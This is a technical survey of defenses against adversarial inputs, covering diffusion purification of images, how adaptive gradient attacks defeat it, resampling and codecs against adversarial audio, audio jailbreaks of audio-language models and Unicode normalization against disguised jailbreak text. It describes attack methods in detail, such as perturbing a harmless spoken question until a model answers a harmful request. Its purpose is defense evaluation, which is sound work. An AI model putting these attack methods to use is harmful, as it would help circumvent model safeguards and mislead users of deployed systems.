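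The generator can produce the resulting image x′, so the nearest generated image is x′ itself. A perfect projector T returns it unchanged, T(x′) = x′, and the classifier makes the same mistake.

The underlying problem is that a classifier can get clean-looking inputs wrong. The digit classifier in this test misclassified 0.7% of ordinary digits, which are clean by definition. Even a purifier that works perfectly still lets an attacker search for mistakes, though only among clean-looking images.

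These images did not fool the real Defense-GAN, because its search for z is imperfect and moved them to other points. Its resistance therefore came partly from its inaccurate projection. An attack with BPDA reduced its accuracy to 55%, which was still the highest among the seven defenses that relied on hidden gradients, though it was tested on the easiest dataset.

### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images. To generate a new image, it starts with pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed DiffPure, which starts from the input instead, after burying it under a moderate amount of noise:

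x(t) = √α(t) · x′ + √(1 − α(t)) · n

Here x′ is the possibly attacked image, n is random Gaussian noise, and t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost pure noise). The factor α(t) falls from 1 to nearly 0 along the way. If β(s) is the rate at which the process adds noise at time s, then α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds). The whole defense looks like this:

```
n = random Gaussian noise
z = sqrt(alpha(t)) * x' + sqrt(1 - alpha(t)) * n
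for s from t down to 0, in small steps:
    use the diffusion model to estimate the noise left in z
    remove a little of it, and add a little fresh noise
classify z
```

With a common noise schedule, noising an image to t = 0.1 keeps about 95% of its contrast and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 41 brightness steps. A perturbation of at most 8 steps is small by comparison. At t = 0.3, only 63% of the contrast remains and the noise reaches about 99 steps, which hides much of the picture along with the perturbation.

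Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images never move further apart as t increases. With enough noise, the two become nearly indistinguishable. They also bounded the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C₁ · √(1/α(t) − 1) + C₂ · ½ ln(1/α(t))

where δ is the perturbation and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The last two terms grow with t, because the diffusion model has to invent whatever the noise destroyed. The first term does not shrink, so the bound shows the danger of too much noise but doesn't prove that the perturbation disappears.

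In the experiments, accuracy on unattacked images fell steadily as t increased, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. The best t was between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the attack.

### The original results

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, where the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, one classifier with DiffPure correctly labeled 70.64% of attacked images and 89.02% of clean images. The best comparable classifier adversarially trained without extra data correctly labeled 65.24% of attacked images. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 out of 255, three classifiers with DiffPure correctly labeled 41% to 44% of attacked images.

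DiffPure also isn't tailored to one kind of attack. In a comparison across three kinds, it kept accuracy between 55% and 71%. A classifier trained against one kind had 49% accuracy on that kind but only 4.8% on another, which warped the image instead of shifting pixel values.

Nie and colleagues tested their own defense with an adaptive attack, which needs gradients through the purifier. Ordinary gradient software stores every intermediate result, so it runs out of memory when the purifier has many steps. They instead used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation to compute the gradient without storing those results. In theory, this gradient is exact.

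### Better gradients

The adjoint method depends on a numerical solver, whose errors can make the gradient inaccurate. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead compute gradients through a surrogate, a shorter version of the purifier that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps and so fits in memory. The attacker then tests the resulting image against the full purifier.

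On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 steps, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% against an attack with adjoint gradients and 46.84% against one with surrogate gradients, so more than 27 points of its apparent robustness came from the poor adjoint gradients. The choice of attack also mattered. With surrogate gradients, AutoAttack left accuracy at 63.60%, while a simpler attack that combines many small steps with EOT reduced it to 46.84%.

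DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy under BPDA, the attack that had broken PixelDefend. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives a plausible reason. Unlike JPEG, a diffusion purifier makes large, structured changes even to clean images, so gradients computed by treating it as the identity function point the attacker in the wrong direction.

Lee and Kim's results for a variant called GDMP show that a weak attack can make a defense look much more robust than it is. GDMP guides the rebuilt image back toward the input so that it loses less content. One form of guidance raised accuracy on clean images from 87.70% to 93.75%, while accuracy under BPDA stayed at about 74%. But under the surrogate attack, the same guidance lowered accuracy from 38.44% to 6.88%, probably because it preserved the perturbation along with the content.

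The comparison with adversarial training also changed. Nie and colleagues had found that putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier made it more robust. With surrogate gradients, adding DiffPure lowered one such classifier's accuracy under attack from 69.03% to 58.24%. On photographs of house numbers, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 34.30%, against 60.90% for the best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison. It did better on ImageNet, roughly matching adversarial training with 38.71%, but Lee and Kim ran only 20 attack steps there instead of 200.

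In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) then computed the full gradient by recalculating intermediate results when needed instead of storing them. With 200 attack steps and 20 random draws per step, DiffPure kept 45.83% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 45.64% with twice as many draws and 46.16% with twice as many steps. This is good evidence that the remaining robustness, as measured by a single purification, was not just due to the attacker's limited compute.

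### Counting more than one purification

DiffPure adds different noise each time, so the same attacked image may fool the classifier on one run and fail on the next. An accuracy of 46% could mean that 46% of images always survive the attack, or that every image survives 46% of the time. A test that purifies each image once cannot distinguish these cases. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) warned in *DiffHammer* that such tests understate the risk when an attacker can resubmit an image.

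Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, repaired faults in earlier gradient code, including a rounding error that made the backward pass run the diffusion model at slightly different times from the forward pass. They then tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with ten purified copies of each image. DiffPure withstood the attack on 17.19% of images when a single misclassified copy counted as a success for the attacker, and on 39.45% when the classifier took a majority vote over the ten copies.

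The 17.19% figure is a harsh measure because the attack checked ten copies at every step and stopped at the first error, which might not recur when the attacker submits the image to a real system. The figure is still relevant to a spam or upload filter that allows unlimited attempts. The majority vote is a fairer measure of what a careful defender could achieve, though ten copies are far too few for the formal guarantees that some voting schemes offer.

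The table shows how the results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 changed. The classifiers and image samples differ slightly between studies.

| Test | Attacker's gradient | Scoring | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | One purification | 71% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened purifier | One purification | 47–51% |
| Li, Sun and colleagues | Full gradient | One purification | 46% |
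| Kassis and colleagues | Repaired full gradient | Majority of ten copies | 39% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Repaired full gradient | All ten copies correct | 17% |

The difference between 71% and 46% was robustness that existed only because good gradients were hard to calculate or took a lot of compute. The 39% under majority vote is more meaningful, since an ordinary classifier gets almost nothing right at this perturbation size.

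MimicDiffusion is a more extreme case, generating its output from pure noise and using the input only for guidance. The paper reports 92.67% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues found that the attack behind this figure had no meaningful gradient, because the guidance requires second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. After they restored these, accuracy with a majority vote over 128 copies fell to 25.78%, lower than DiffPure's.

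### Does purification remove the perturbation?

Much of DiffPure's robustness seems to come from randomness rather than from cleaning the image. Nie and colleagues saw an early hint of this when they replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one. With the same diffusion model and the same t, accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested the idea by giving the attacker the exact random draws, and concluded that these purifiers mainly avoid the attacker's most effective directions and can do little to remove a perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise found that purification rarely restores the model's original response and more often smooths the perturbation into a consistent direction.

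Kassis and colleagues go further and argue that an adaptive attack can make the purifier itself produce adversarial images that fool the classifier. The diffusion model is a neural network with errors, so an attacker can steer its output by following the gradient through it. Their formal proof largely restates what following that gradient means, so their measurements are the stronger evidence.

### Perturbations made of gradual changes

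Most attacks change each pixel almost independently of its neighbors, and DiffPure's noise hides such fine patterns well. Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that spreads its changes smoothly over neighboring pixels. For each pixel, the attacker learns a small filter that mixes that pixel with its neighbors. The attack limits how different the image looks according to LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity, instead of limiting each pixel's change.

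The attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10, even with a majority vote over 128 copies. On ImageNet, it reduced accuracy to 0% for all three classifiers. Combining DiffPure with adversarial training didn't help either, as accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.78%.

This resembles the argument against Defense-GAN. Gradual changes in shading are common in clean photographs, so a diffusion model is unlikely to remove them. The result doesn't contradict the 39% above, because the attacker may change individual pixels by more than 8 steps. But Nie and colleagues had presented DiffPure as a defense against unseen kinds of attack, and the LPIPS limit comes from earlier work in which such changes were judged hard to notice.

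*TARO* (2026) also measured 0.0% accuracy for a DiffPure variant under this attack. It reports that its own purifier is substantially more robust, but PixelDefend, DiffPure and MimicDiffusion all seemed robust until other researchers attacked them.

### A direct comparison with JPEG

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested purifiers in front of a shopping agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text. The agent looks at a web page with five products and picks the one the user asked for. The attacker alters the photo of a wrong product by up to 64 steps per pixel, which is visible but leaves the product recognizable.

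Lin and colleagues purified each page in overlapping tiles at its original size to keep small details. Some purifiers added more noise to the regions that the agent's vision system responded to most. The table shows how often the agent still picked the right product on 60 attacked pages.

| Defense | Attacker doesn't know the defense | Attacker knows the defense |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
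| Random noise, 16 steps | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, t = 0.2 everywhere | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Diffusion, t = 0.4 in key regions and 0.2 elsewhere | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion, t = 0.4 in key regions and 0.3 elsewhere | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Diffusion's advantage over JPEG is large even when the attacker adapts. The JPEG setting and the purifier with t = 0.4 and 0.2 each lower the agent's accuracy on clean pages by 3 points. However, the adaptive attack was light, with 60 steps and two random draws per step, compared with the 200 steps and 20 draws that Li, Sun and colleagues used against DiffPure. Lin and colleagues therefore describe the right-hand figures for diffusion as upper bounds. The 80.8% may be partly due to the amount of compute needed to attack through so much noise.

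They also tested a purifier that chooses t for each input by estimating how suspicious the input looks. For photos with a gradual perturbation, the estimate was only about 1% higher than for clean photos. Against attackers unaware of the defense, this purifier kept 56.7% accuracy, while a fixed t = 0.175 that lost the same accuracy on clean pages kept 75.0%. An attack that looks like clean data can therefore also mislead a defense that relies on estimating how suspicious an input is.

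### The same method for sound

Diffusion purification can be applied to audio with few changes. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) notes that researchers applied DiffPure's principle with a diffusion model for audio waveforms. In AudioPure, the defender adds noise to a recording, removes it with the diffusion model, and passes the result to a speech recognizer.

*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested AudioPure against small perturbations that make speech recognizers mistranscribe speech. Word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken, so it can exceed 100%. On English recordings, the attack raised the word error rate of the recognizer VibeVoice-ASR from 1.4% to 103.9%. AudioPure lowered it to 21.6%, the best result among nine defenses, though one recording still had an error rate of 92%.

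Some of the remaining errors may come from AudioPure itself. When the recordings contained only ordinary random noise, AudioPure raised the error rate from 3.9% to 8.7%.

Zhang and colleagues call these defenses adaptive, but the attack was static because they optimized the perturbations on other speech models without running AudioPure. The 21.6% therefore comes from the easier kind of test, in which DiffPure also did well. Kassis and colleagues expect speech purifiers to share DiffPure's weakness because their argument concerns the diffusion process, not images in particular, but they tested only images.

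## Do resampling and compression stop adversarial audio?

Lowering a recording's sampling rate or compressing it often breaks an audio attack, but the result depends heavily on the attack and the model. An MP3 setting that breaks most of a set of jailbreaks on one model may break none on another. Neural codecs, which compress sound with a trained network, seem to protect much better, but much of that protection disappears when the attacker accounts for them. Attacks that use a plausible new sound instead of added noise can survive heavy processing.

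### What resampling removes

A digital recording is a list of amplitudes, each giving the height of the sound wave at one moment. The sampling rate is the number of amplitudes per second, and many speech models use 16,000, or 16 kHz. A recording with sampling rate f_s can only represent frequencies below

f_max = f_s / 2

Sampled audio can only represent frequencies below half the sampling rate, a threshold called the Nyquist limit, because a wave needs more than two samples per cycle to be distinguished from a slower one. At a sampling rate of 8 kHz, for example, the limit is 4 kHz, and a 5 kHz tone produces the same samples as a 3 kHz tone. A well-designed resampler therefore filters out everything above the new limit before discarding samples, since an attacker could otherwise exploit these false low tones.

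Resampling audio from 16 kHz to 8 kHz and back removes everything above 4 kHz. The second conversion restores the number of samples but computes the new ones from those that remain, so the lost frequencies don't return. Speech remains fairly easy to understand. Most of the energy in vowels lies below 4 kHz, and traditional telephone lines carried little above 3.4 kHz, although sounds such as "s" and "f" become harder to tell apart.

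If an attacker spreads a perturbation's energy evenly between 0 and 8 kHz, resampling that removes everything above 4 kHz removes half of that energy. The other half passes through unchanged, so resampling protects the model only if the attack fails without the half that was removed. An attacker who knows about the defense can include the filter in the optimization and keep the whole perturbation below 4 kHz. Because the filter is differentiable, the attacker doesn't need BPDA, the substitute-gradient method used against JPEG.

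### Rounding and lossy compression

Amplitude quantization rounds each amplitude to the nearest multiple of a chosen number. A common recording format stores amplitudes as whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Suppose a defender rounds them to multiples of 256, and an attacker has raised every amplitude by 33, about 0.1% of the maximum. In a silent passage the amplitudes are near 0, so rounding sets them to 0 and removes the attacker's change.

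Amplitudes in speech vary constantly, so about 33 in every 256 are close enough to a quantization boundary for the attacker's change to push them across. Each of those jumps by 256, so the average change is still 33. In loud passages, quantization therefore masks the perturbation with noise more than it removes it.

MP3 compression relies on the limits of hearing. A loud sound hides quieter ones that are close to it in pitch and time, an effect called masking. An MP3 encoder splits the recording into short windows and frequency bands, estimates how much noise each band can hide, and rounds the band as coarsely as that allows. According to *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022), several studies proposed MP3 as a defense because it removes signals that people can't perceive. Those signals seem to include inaudible adversarial perturbations.

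How much compression discards depends on the bitrate, the amount of data allowed per second. At a high bitrate, an encoder can keep a lot of inaudible detail. An attacker who doesn't need the perturbation to be inaudible can also make it loud enough that the encoder has to preserve it.

MP3 did weaken a very quiet attack in *Never Stop Speaking* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026). The attack makes a speech model keep generating long after it should have finished its answer, to waste the operator's computing power. Without compression, it raised the average output of two models from about 200 tokens to more than 900. It changed each amplitude by at most 0.01% of the maximum, or about 3 steps on the scale above. Cheng and colleagues did not optimize the attack to survive compression, and they warn that an adaptive attacker could.

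### Comparing transcripts

A transformation can help to detect an attack even if it doesn't repair the recording. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, transcribe each recording twice, once as received and once after a transformation, and compare the results. If f is the speech recognizer, T the transformation and d a measure of the difference between two transcripts, the detector raises an alarm when

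d(f(x), f(T(x))) > threshold

For example, a clean recording of "turn on the lights" should produce nearly the same transcript before and after downsampling. An attacked version may produce "open the front door" before downsampling and something else after. Any large change in the transcript exposes the attack, even if the transformation doesn't recover the true words. This is the audio counterpart of the detector that compares a classifier's answers on an original image and a smoothed copy.

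Hussain and colleagues designed WaveGuard to work with any speech recognizer without retraining it. *aaeCAPTCHA* reports that WaveGuard detected four existing attacks with high success rates, using transformations such as quantization, downsampling and filtering.

An adaptive attacker has to make both transcripts agree on the same wrong words. If y* is the transcript the attacker wants, the attack minimizes the sum of two losses:

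ℓ(f(x′), y*) + ℓ(f(T(x′)), y*)

This is harder than fooling the recognizer once, and the attacker may need a louder perturbation. In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) found evidence of a similar effect with a different defense. They designed an attack to get around their changes to a speech recognizer, but the perturbations in the resulting recordings were still clearly audible, a finding they supported with a crowd-sourced listening test.

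Forcing an attack to become audible helps when someone is listening, such as the owner of a voice assistant at home. It helps much less when a service processes uploaded files automatically.

WaveGuard's comparison also suits speech recognizers better than models that answer questions about audio. A recognizer should give one transcript per recording, but a question-answering model can word the same answer in many ways, so a difference between two of its answers is weaker evidence of an attack.

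### Weakening an attack without removing it

Many audio defenses reduce an attack's effect while moving the recording further from the original. In *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this on attacks that stop a system from recognizing who is speaking. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the system is set to reject the right speaker as often as it accepts a wrong one.

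For male speakers, one attack raised this rate from 1.2% to 56.7%. Quantization lowered it to 18.5%, compression with AAC (a format similar to MP3) to 21.6%, and the addition of random noise to 13.0%. None of these defenses restored normal performance, even though the attack was not adapted to them.

Both defenses also moved the attacked recordings further from the originals, raising the mean squared difference from 22.7 to 64.4 after quantization and to 138.9 after adding noise. They didn't restore the original sound, so they probably worked by disturbing the perturbation's precise pattern.

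Chen and colleagues trained a denoiser on ordinary background noise, but it had almost no effect, leaving the error rate at 56.6%. A denoiser trained on examples of the same attack lowered the rate to 30.7%. Training on attack examples worked much better against perturbations from a fixed neural network, where the error rate fell from 18.6% to 1.3%, nearly the level for clean speech. A defender who can collect examples of an attack may therefore be able to remove its perturbations, but only if the attacker keeps generating them in a predictable way.

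Zhang and colleagues got similar results on the speech recognizer VibeVoice-ASR when they tested defenses other than the diffusion purifier AudioPure. The table gives the word error rate on English recordings. The column for ordinary noise shows how much damage a transformation does without an attack.

| Transformation | Speech with ordinary noise | Attacked speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 103.9% |
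| Resampling | 5.3% | 55.8% |
| Conversion to a mel spectrogram and back | 6.6% | 59.0% |
| Amplitude quantization | 3.0% | 73.4% |
| Band filtering | 20.3% | 71.1% |
| Speed change | 57.5% | 89.9% |
| Denoiser (a speech-cleaning model) | 1.7% | 42.9% |
| DeepFilterNet3 (another speech-cleaning model) | 1.1% | 37.8% |

A mel spectrogram shows how much energy a sound has at each time and pitch, with coarser steps at high pitches. Converting a recording to a mel spectrogram and back discards fine detail in the wave. The conversion still left more than half of the words wrong, as did every other transformation except the two speech-cleaning models.

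Resampling may have done poorly because Zhang and colleagues hid the perturbation by penalizing any part of it above the masking threshold, which pushed it toward the times and frequencies where the speech is strong. A filter that keeps those frequencies to preserve the speech also keeps much of the attack. MP3 compression might do better because it rounds masked detail coarsely, but the table's tests did not include it.

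A detector like WaveGuard might still catch many of these recordings. Resampling cut the error rate from 103.9% to 55.8%, so it must have changed many transcripts, even though the new ones were still wrong.

The speech-cleaning models protected VibeVoice better than they protected Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. Whisper's error rate was 125.9% without a defense and 96.8% and 114.0% after cleaning. Zhang and colleagues used Whisper's encoder to build the perturbations but had no access to VibeVoice. An attack may withstand a defense better on a model that the attacker can study directly, so tests on other models can make a defense look better than it is.

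### Neural codecs

A neural codec uses one trained network to turn sound into numbers and another to turn the numbers back into sound. In between, many codecs replace the numbers with a stack of codes, a step called residual vector quantization. Let r₁ be the first network's output for a short stretch of sound. The codec looks up the nearest entry q₁ in a learned list called a codebook, subtracts it, and passes the remainder to the next codebook:

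q_k = the entry in codebook k nearest to r_k

r_{k+1} = r_k − q_k

The second network rebuilds the sound from the sum q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N. The depth N sets how much detail survives.

Real codecs do this with long lists of numbers, but the effect is easier to see with a single number. Suppose the first codebook contains 0 and 1, the second contains −0.25, 0 and 0.25, and the third contains −0.05, 0 and 0.05. With a depth of three, the codec stores 0.75 as 1 − 0.25 + 0 and 0.80 as 1 − 0.25 + 0.05, so an attacker's change from 0.75 to 0.80 survives. With a depth of two, both become 0.75 and the change disappears.

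In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) tested three neural codecs in front of small versions of two speech recognizers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. The attacks were designed to cause as many transcription errors as possible, not to produce particular words. The static attack didn't account for the codec and could change each sample's amplitude by up to 0.1% of the maximum. The adaptive attack combined BPDA with EOT, which averages over random variations, and could change each sample's amplitude by up to 0.5% of the maximum. The table shows the word error rates.

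| Transformation | Whisper, static | wav2vec, static | Whisper, adaptive | wav2vec, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% | 76.8% | 17.4% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% | 59.2% | 21.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 6.3% | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 5.2% | 7.0% | 5.2% |

EnCodec, DAC and Mimi are the neural codecs, while Opus is a conventional codec common in internet calls. The top row shows an ordinary attack at each size, because with no transformation the attacker has nothing to adapt to. On clean speech with no codec, the error rates were 5.3% for Whisper and 3.9% for wav2vec.

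Wav2vec performed worse under the static attack with MP3 or Opus compression than with no defense. Prescott and colleagues ran MP3 and Opus at 8 and 4.5 kilobits per second to compare them with the neural codecs, and such low bitrates damage speech badly. The neural codecs preserved the speech better at a similar or lower bitrate and removed more of the attack's effect.

In the static tests, an intermediate depth often gave the fewest errors, because a shallow stack discarded too much speech and a deep one preserved more of the perturbation.

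The adaptive results for Whisper look suspicious because the adaptive attacker caused fewer errors than the static one through every neural codec, even though it could make changes five times as large. Allowing larger changes should never help the defender, so the attack was failing to find good perturbations. BPDA treated the codec as the identity function when computing gradients, which ignores how the codec chooses its codes.

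Prescott and colleagues then replaced the abrupt choice of the nearest codebook entry with a weighted average of all the entries. If r is the input to a codebook and e_j is one of its entries, that entry gets the weight

w_j = exp(−‖r − e_j‖² / τ) / Σ_i exp(−‖r − e_i‖² / τ)

The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights favor the nearest entry. A large τ spreads the weight over many entries, so the attacker can see how a small change in the sound would change the weights. As τ approaches 0, the average approaches the entry the codec would actually select. The attacker lowers τ from about 1 to 0.1 during the optimization, then tests the result on the unmodified codec.

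This attack caused substantially more errors than the other two at shallow and intermediate depths. Under it, adding more codes often reduced errors or made little difference, although the pattern varied between codecs and recognizers. The attack also largely removed the advantage that an intermediate depth had in the static tests, so a defender who chose the depth from those tests would lose most of the expected benefit.

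Even this attack may not be the worst case, because Prescott and colleagues used one schedule for τ instead of tuning it for each codec. They also didn't test attacks designed to produce a chosen transcript. Producing a chosen transcript is usually harder than causing arbitrary errors, so a codec might resist these attacks better.

### Jailbreaks hidden in ordinary speech

Audio-language models take sound as input and answer in text or speech, so an attacker can jailbreak them with a recording. In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025), an altered recording of the harmless question "How's the weather today?" makes the model give a harmful answer to a different request. The attack first searches for a harmful answer that the target model can produce, then optimizes a perturbation of the weather question until the model gives that answer.

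The perturbation is clearly audible. It can change each amplitude by up to 20% of the maximum, 2,000 times the limit in the attack by Cheng and colleagues. Five listeners still identified the spoken words correctly in all 66 clips they heard, though the clips contained only two different phrases, so repetition may have helped.

The researchers applied common transformations to the finished recordings without re-optimizing the recordings afterward. The table shows the attack success rate for 23 harmful requests on three open models, Phi-4-Multimodal and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni.

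| Transformation | Phi-4 | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 87.0% | 78.3% |
| Resampling to 8 kHz | 43.5% | 13.0% | 17.4% |
| MP3, 128 kilobits per second | 69.6% | 26.1% | 34.8% |
| MP3, 32 kilobits per second | 43.5% | 21.7% | 30.4% |
| AAC, 128 kilobits per second | 56.5% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| Light random noise | 73.9% | 30.4% | 52.2% |

With only 23 requests, each one is worth 4.3 percentage points, so the apparent rise on Phi-4 under light noise is one extra success. The larger differences are harder to attribute to chance. MP3 at 128 kilobits per second did not protect Phi-4 but stopped more than half of the otherwise successful attacks on both Qwen models. AAC at the same bitrate stopped far fewer of the attacks on Qwen.

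Resampling to 8 kHz worked best overall, but it didn't remove the whole perturbation, which spanned many frequency bands, including those that resampling keeps. On the Qwen models, removing the upper bands was usually enough to break the attack, but on Phi-4 the remaining perturbation still worked for 10 of the 23 requests. These were static attacks, so an attacker who planned for resampling might well do better.

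### Attacks through a loudspeaker

An attacker who can't send a file to a model may be able to play a sound near someone's device. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, optimized short bursts of noise to make the open model Qwen2-Audio output phrases such as "Hey Qwen", which a real assistant might treat as a signal to start listening. The researchers played the noise from a laptop, recorded it on a phone, and gave the recording to the model.

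Loudspeakers and microphones change a sound in several ways. They strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, the room adds echoes and background noise, and the recording may start at any moment. In rough terms, the model receives

recording = h ∗ x′ + n

where x′ is the attacker's sound, h describes how the equipment and room alter each frequency and add echoes (∗ stands for this filtering), and n is noise. An attacker can prepare for these changes by using EOT with simulated distortions.

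Sadasivan and colleagues simulated three distortions: random shifts in time, random noise, and the removal of random frequency bands. When they simulated none of these, the attack never worked over the air. Simulating time shifts and missing bands together raised its success rate to 70%, and adding random noise raised it to 100%.

Designing adversarial audio to survive playback through a loudspeaker also helps it survive digital preprocessing, because both change the sound in similar ways. Resampling to a lower rate removes high frequencies, as a cheap loudspeaker may, and the rounding in a lossy codec acts partly like added noise. An attacker who has optimized a sound to work when any one of several frequency bands is missing has already prepared for some filters.

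But the overlap is only partial. Sadasivan and colleagues tested both the original noise file and the phone recording of it against defenses they had not simulated. The table shows how often each version made the model output "Hey Qwen".

| Transformation | Original file | Phone recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling rate × 0.8 or × 1.2 | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling rate × 0.4, × 0.6 or × 1.4 | 0% | 0% |
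| Noise reduction at 75% strength | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at full strength | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec, 1.5 to 12 kilobits per second | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec, 24 kilobits per second | 50% | 0% |

The attack survived moderate changes in sampling rate in the original file, but none in the phone recording. Playback had probably distorted the attack so much that a further small change was enough to break it. The phone recording results are more relevant to attacks played through the air, because a defender's preprocessing then acts on sound that the room has already distorted.

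Lost frequencies can't explain all of these failures, because raising the sampling rate by 40% discards no frequencies and still stopped the attack completely. The sound may have reached the model stretched or compressed in time, a change the attacker had not simulated.

EnCodec stopped the attack at every setting except the highest bitrate, 24 kilobits per second, where the original attack file still worked half the time. EnCodec uses a stack of 32 codes at that bitrate, so the result fits the finding that deeper stacks preserve more of a static attack.

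The percentages come from ten repeated runs with a single target phrase, so they are weak evidence of how often other attacks would survive. Sadasivan and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows about these defenses can plan for them. In their experiments, shifting the sound in time broke attacks unless the researchers had optimized the attacks with such shifts.

Timing may also help explain the odd MP3 results for Qwen2.5-Omni. Cutting the MP3 bitrate from 128 to 32 kilobits per second barely changed the attack's success on those models, so the amount of discarded detail was probably not the main cause. MP3 encoders usually add a little padding at the start of a file, and unless the decoder trims it, the recording starts slightly late. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* did not test this explanation.

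### New sounds instead of added noise

An attacker who doesn't need to preserve a particular recording can create a new one. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026), Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer attacked CLAP, a family of models that place sounds and written descriptions in a shared space, where a recording of a dog is close to the words "a dog barking". Many other audio systems use CLAP models as components.

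The attack might generate a meow that CLAP places near "gunshot". The attacker starts with an audio generator fine-tuned on one kind of sound. As the generator builds a new recording, the attacker uses gradients from four public CLAP models to nudge each step toward the target description. The attacker makes ten candidates, uses two other audio models to discard any that no longer resemble the original kind of sound, and keeps the most effective of the rest.

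On each of two sets of everyday sounds, about 74% of these recordings still made a CLAP model choose the attacker's target class after being converted to 8 kHz and back. They also withstood strong MP3 compression, filtering and random noise better than added-noise attacks did. The attacker had not planned for any of these transformations, so even a static attack of this kind can survive them.

Faint noise may depend on a precise pattern that resampling and compression easily disrupt. But a generated meow can carry its misleading features in the broad shape of the sound, which both processes are meant to preserve. As in the attack on Defense-GAN, there may be no separate perturbation to remove. Torp and colleagues give a related explanation for why their sounds also fool models they weren't built for, but have not tested it.

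The 74% comes from a model that the attacker had used to build the sounds. Torp and colleagues also tested Audio Flamingo 2, which has its own separately trained CLAP encoder. They played the sounds through a small loudspeaker and recorded them on a phone, and 18% to 19% still produced the attacker's target class. Added-noise attacks succeeded 1% to 12% of the time. Audio Flamingo 2 correctly identified only 40% to 49% of clean digital recordings.

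These experiments covered sounds such as sirens, animals and gunshots, not speech. Torp and colleagues did not ask people to listen to the results. A candidate passed if either of the two judging models was at least 90% confident that it still belonged to the original category. Some of the "meows" may therefore sound strange to a person, or even a little like the target, which would make the model's answer less of a mistake.

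## What do Unicode normalization and retokenization stop?

Unicode normalization stops disguises that rely on variant encodings of a character, such as full-width or circled letters. It leaves look-alike letters from other alphabets and most invisible characters in place, so a defender has to handle those separately. Random retokenization often weakens an optimized jailbreak suffix, but it can also make a model less likely to refuse a plainly worded harmful request. Restoring the standard tokens avoids that risk but doesn't stop the suffix.

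### From characters to tokens

The Unicode standard gives each character a number called a code point, such as U+0041 for capital A, and an encoding turns code points into the bytes that computers store. In UTF-8, the encoding that nearly all websites use, A takes one byte, £ takes two and € takes three. A font determines each character's shape on the screen.

A language model's tokenizer splits the stored text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and gives the model each token's number, not the shapes of the characters. Two strings that look identical to a person can therefore reach the model as different tokens.

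Many such differences are accidental. One program may store é as a single code point, while another stores a plain e followed by an accent. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) describes Unicode's two kinds of equivalence for these cases. Canonically equivalent characters should always look and behave the same, as the two versions of é do. Compatibility-equivalent characters share an abstract meaning but differ in appearance or behavior, as 1 and ① do.

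NFC normalization splits characters into their canonical parts and recombines them, so both versions of é become the same single code point. NFKC also replaces compatibility variants with their plain equivalents.

| Input | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| e followed by a separate accent | é | é |
| The joined letters ﬁ, stored as one character | Unchanged | f and i |
| 2⁵ | Unchanged | 25 |
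| ① | Unchanged | 1 |
| Full-width Ａ | Unchanged | A |
| Cyrillic а | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| A zero-width space inside a word | Unchanged | Unchanged |

NFKC removes a lot of variation. Di Cristofaro applied it to 8,160 different characters, either Latin or shared between writing systems, and only 5,850 remained. It can also change the meaning of text, for example by turning 2⁵, which equals 32, into 25.

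The result also depends on the software. SketchEngine, a text-analysis tool that applies NFKC, left some variants of c and q unchanged. Di Cristofaro suspects that this was deliberate, but an outdated copy of the Unicode tables could have the same effect. A defender should test the normalizer, because an attacker needs only one variant that it misses.

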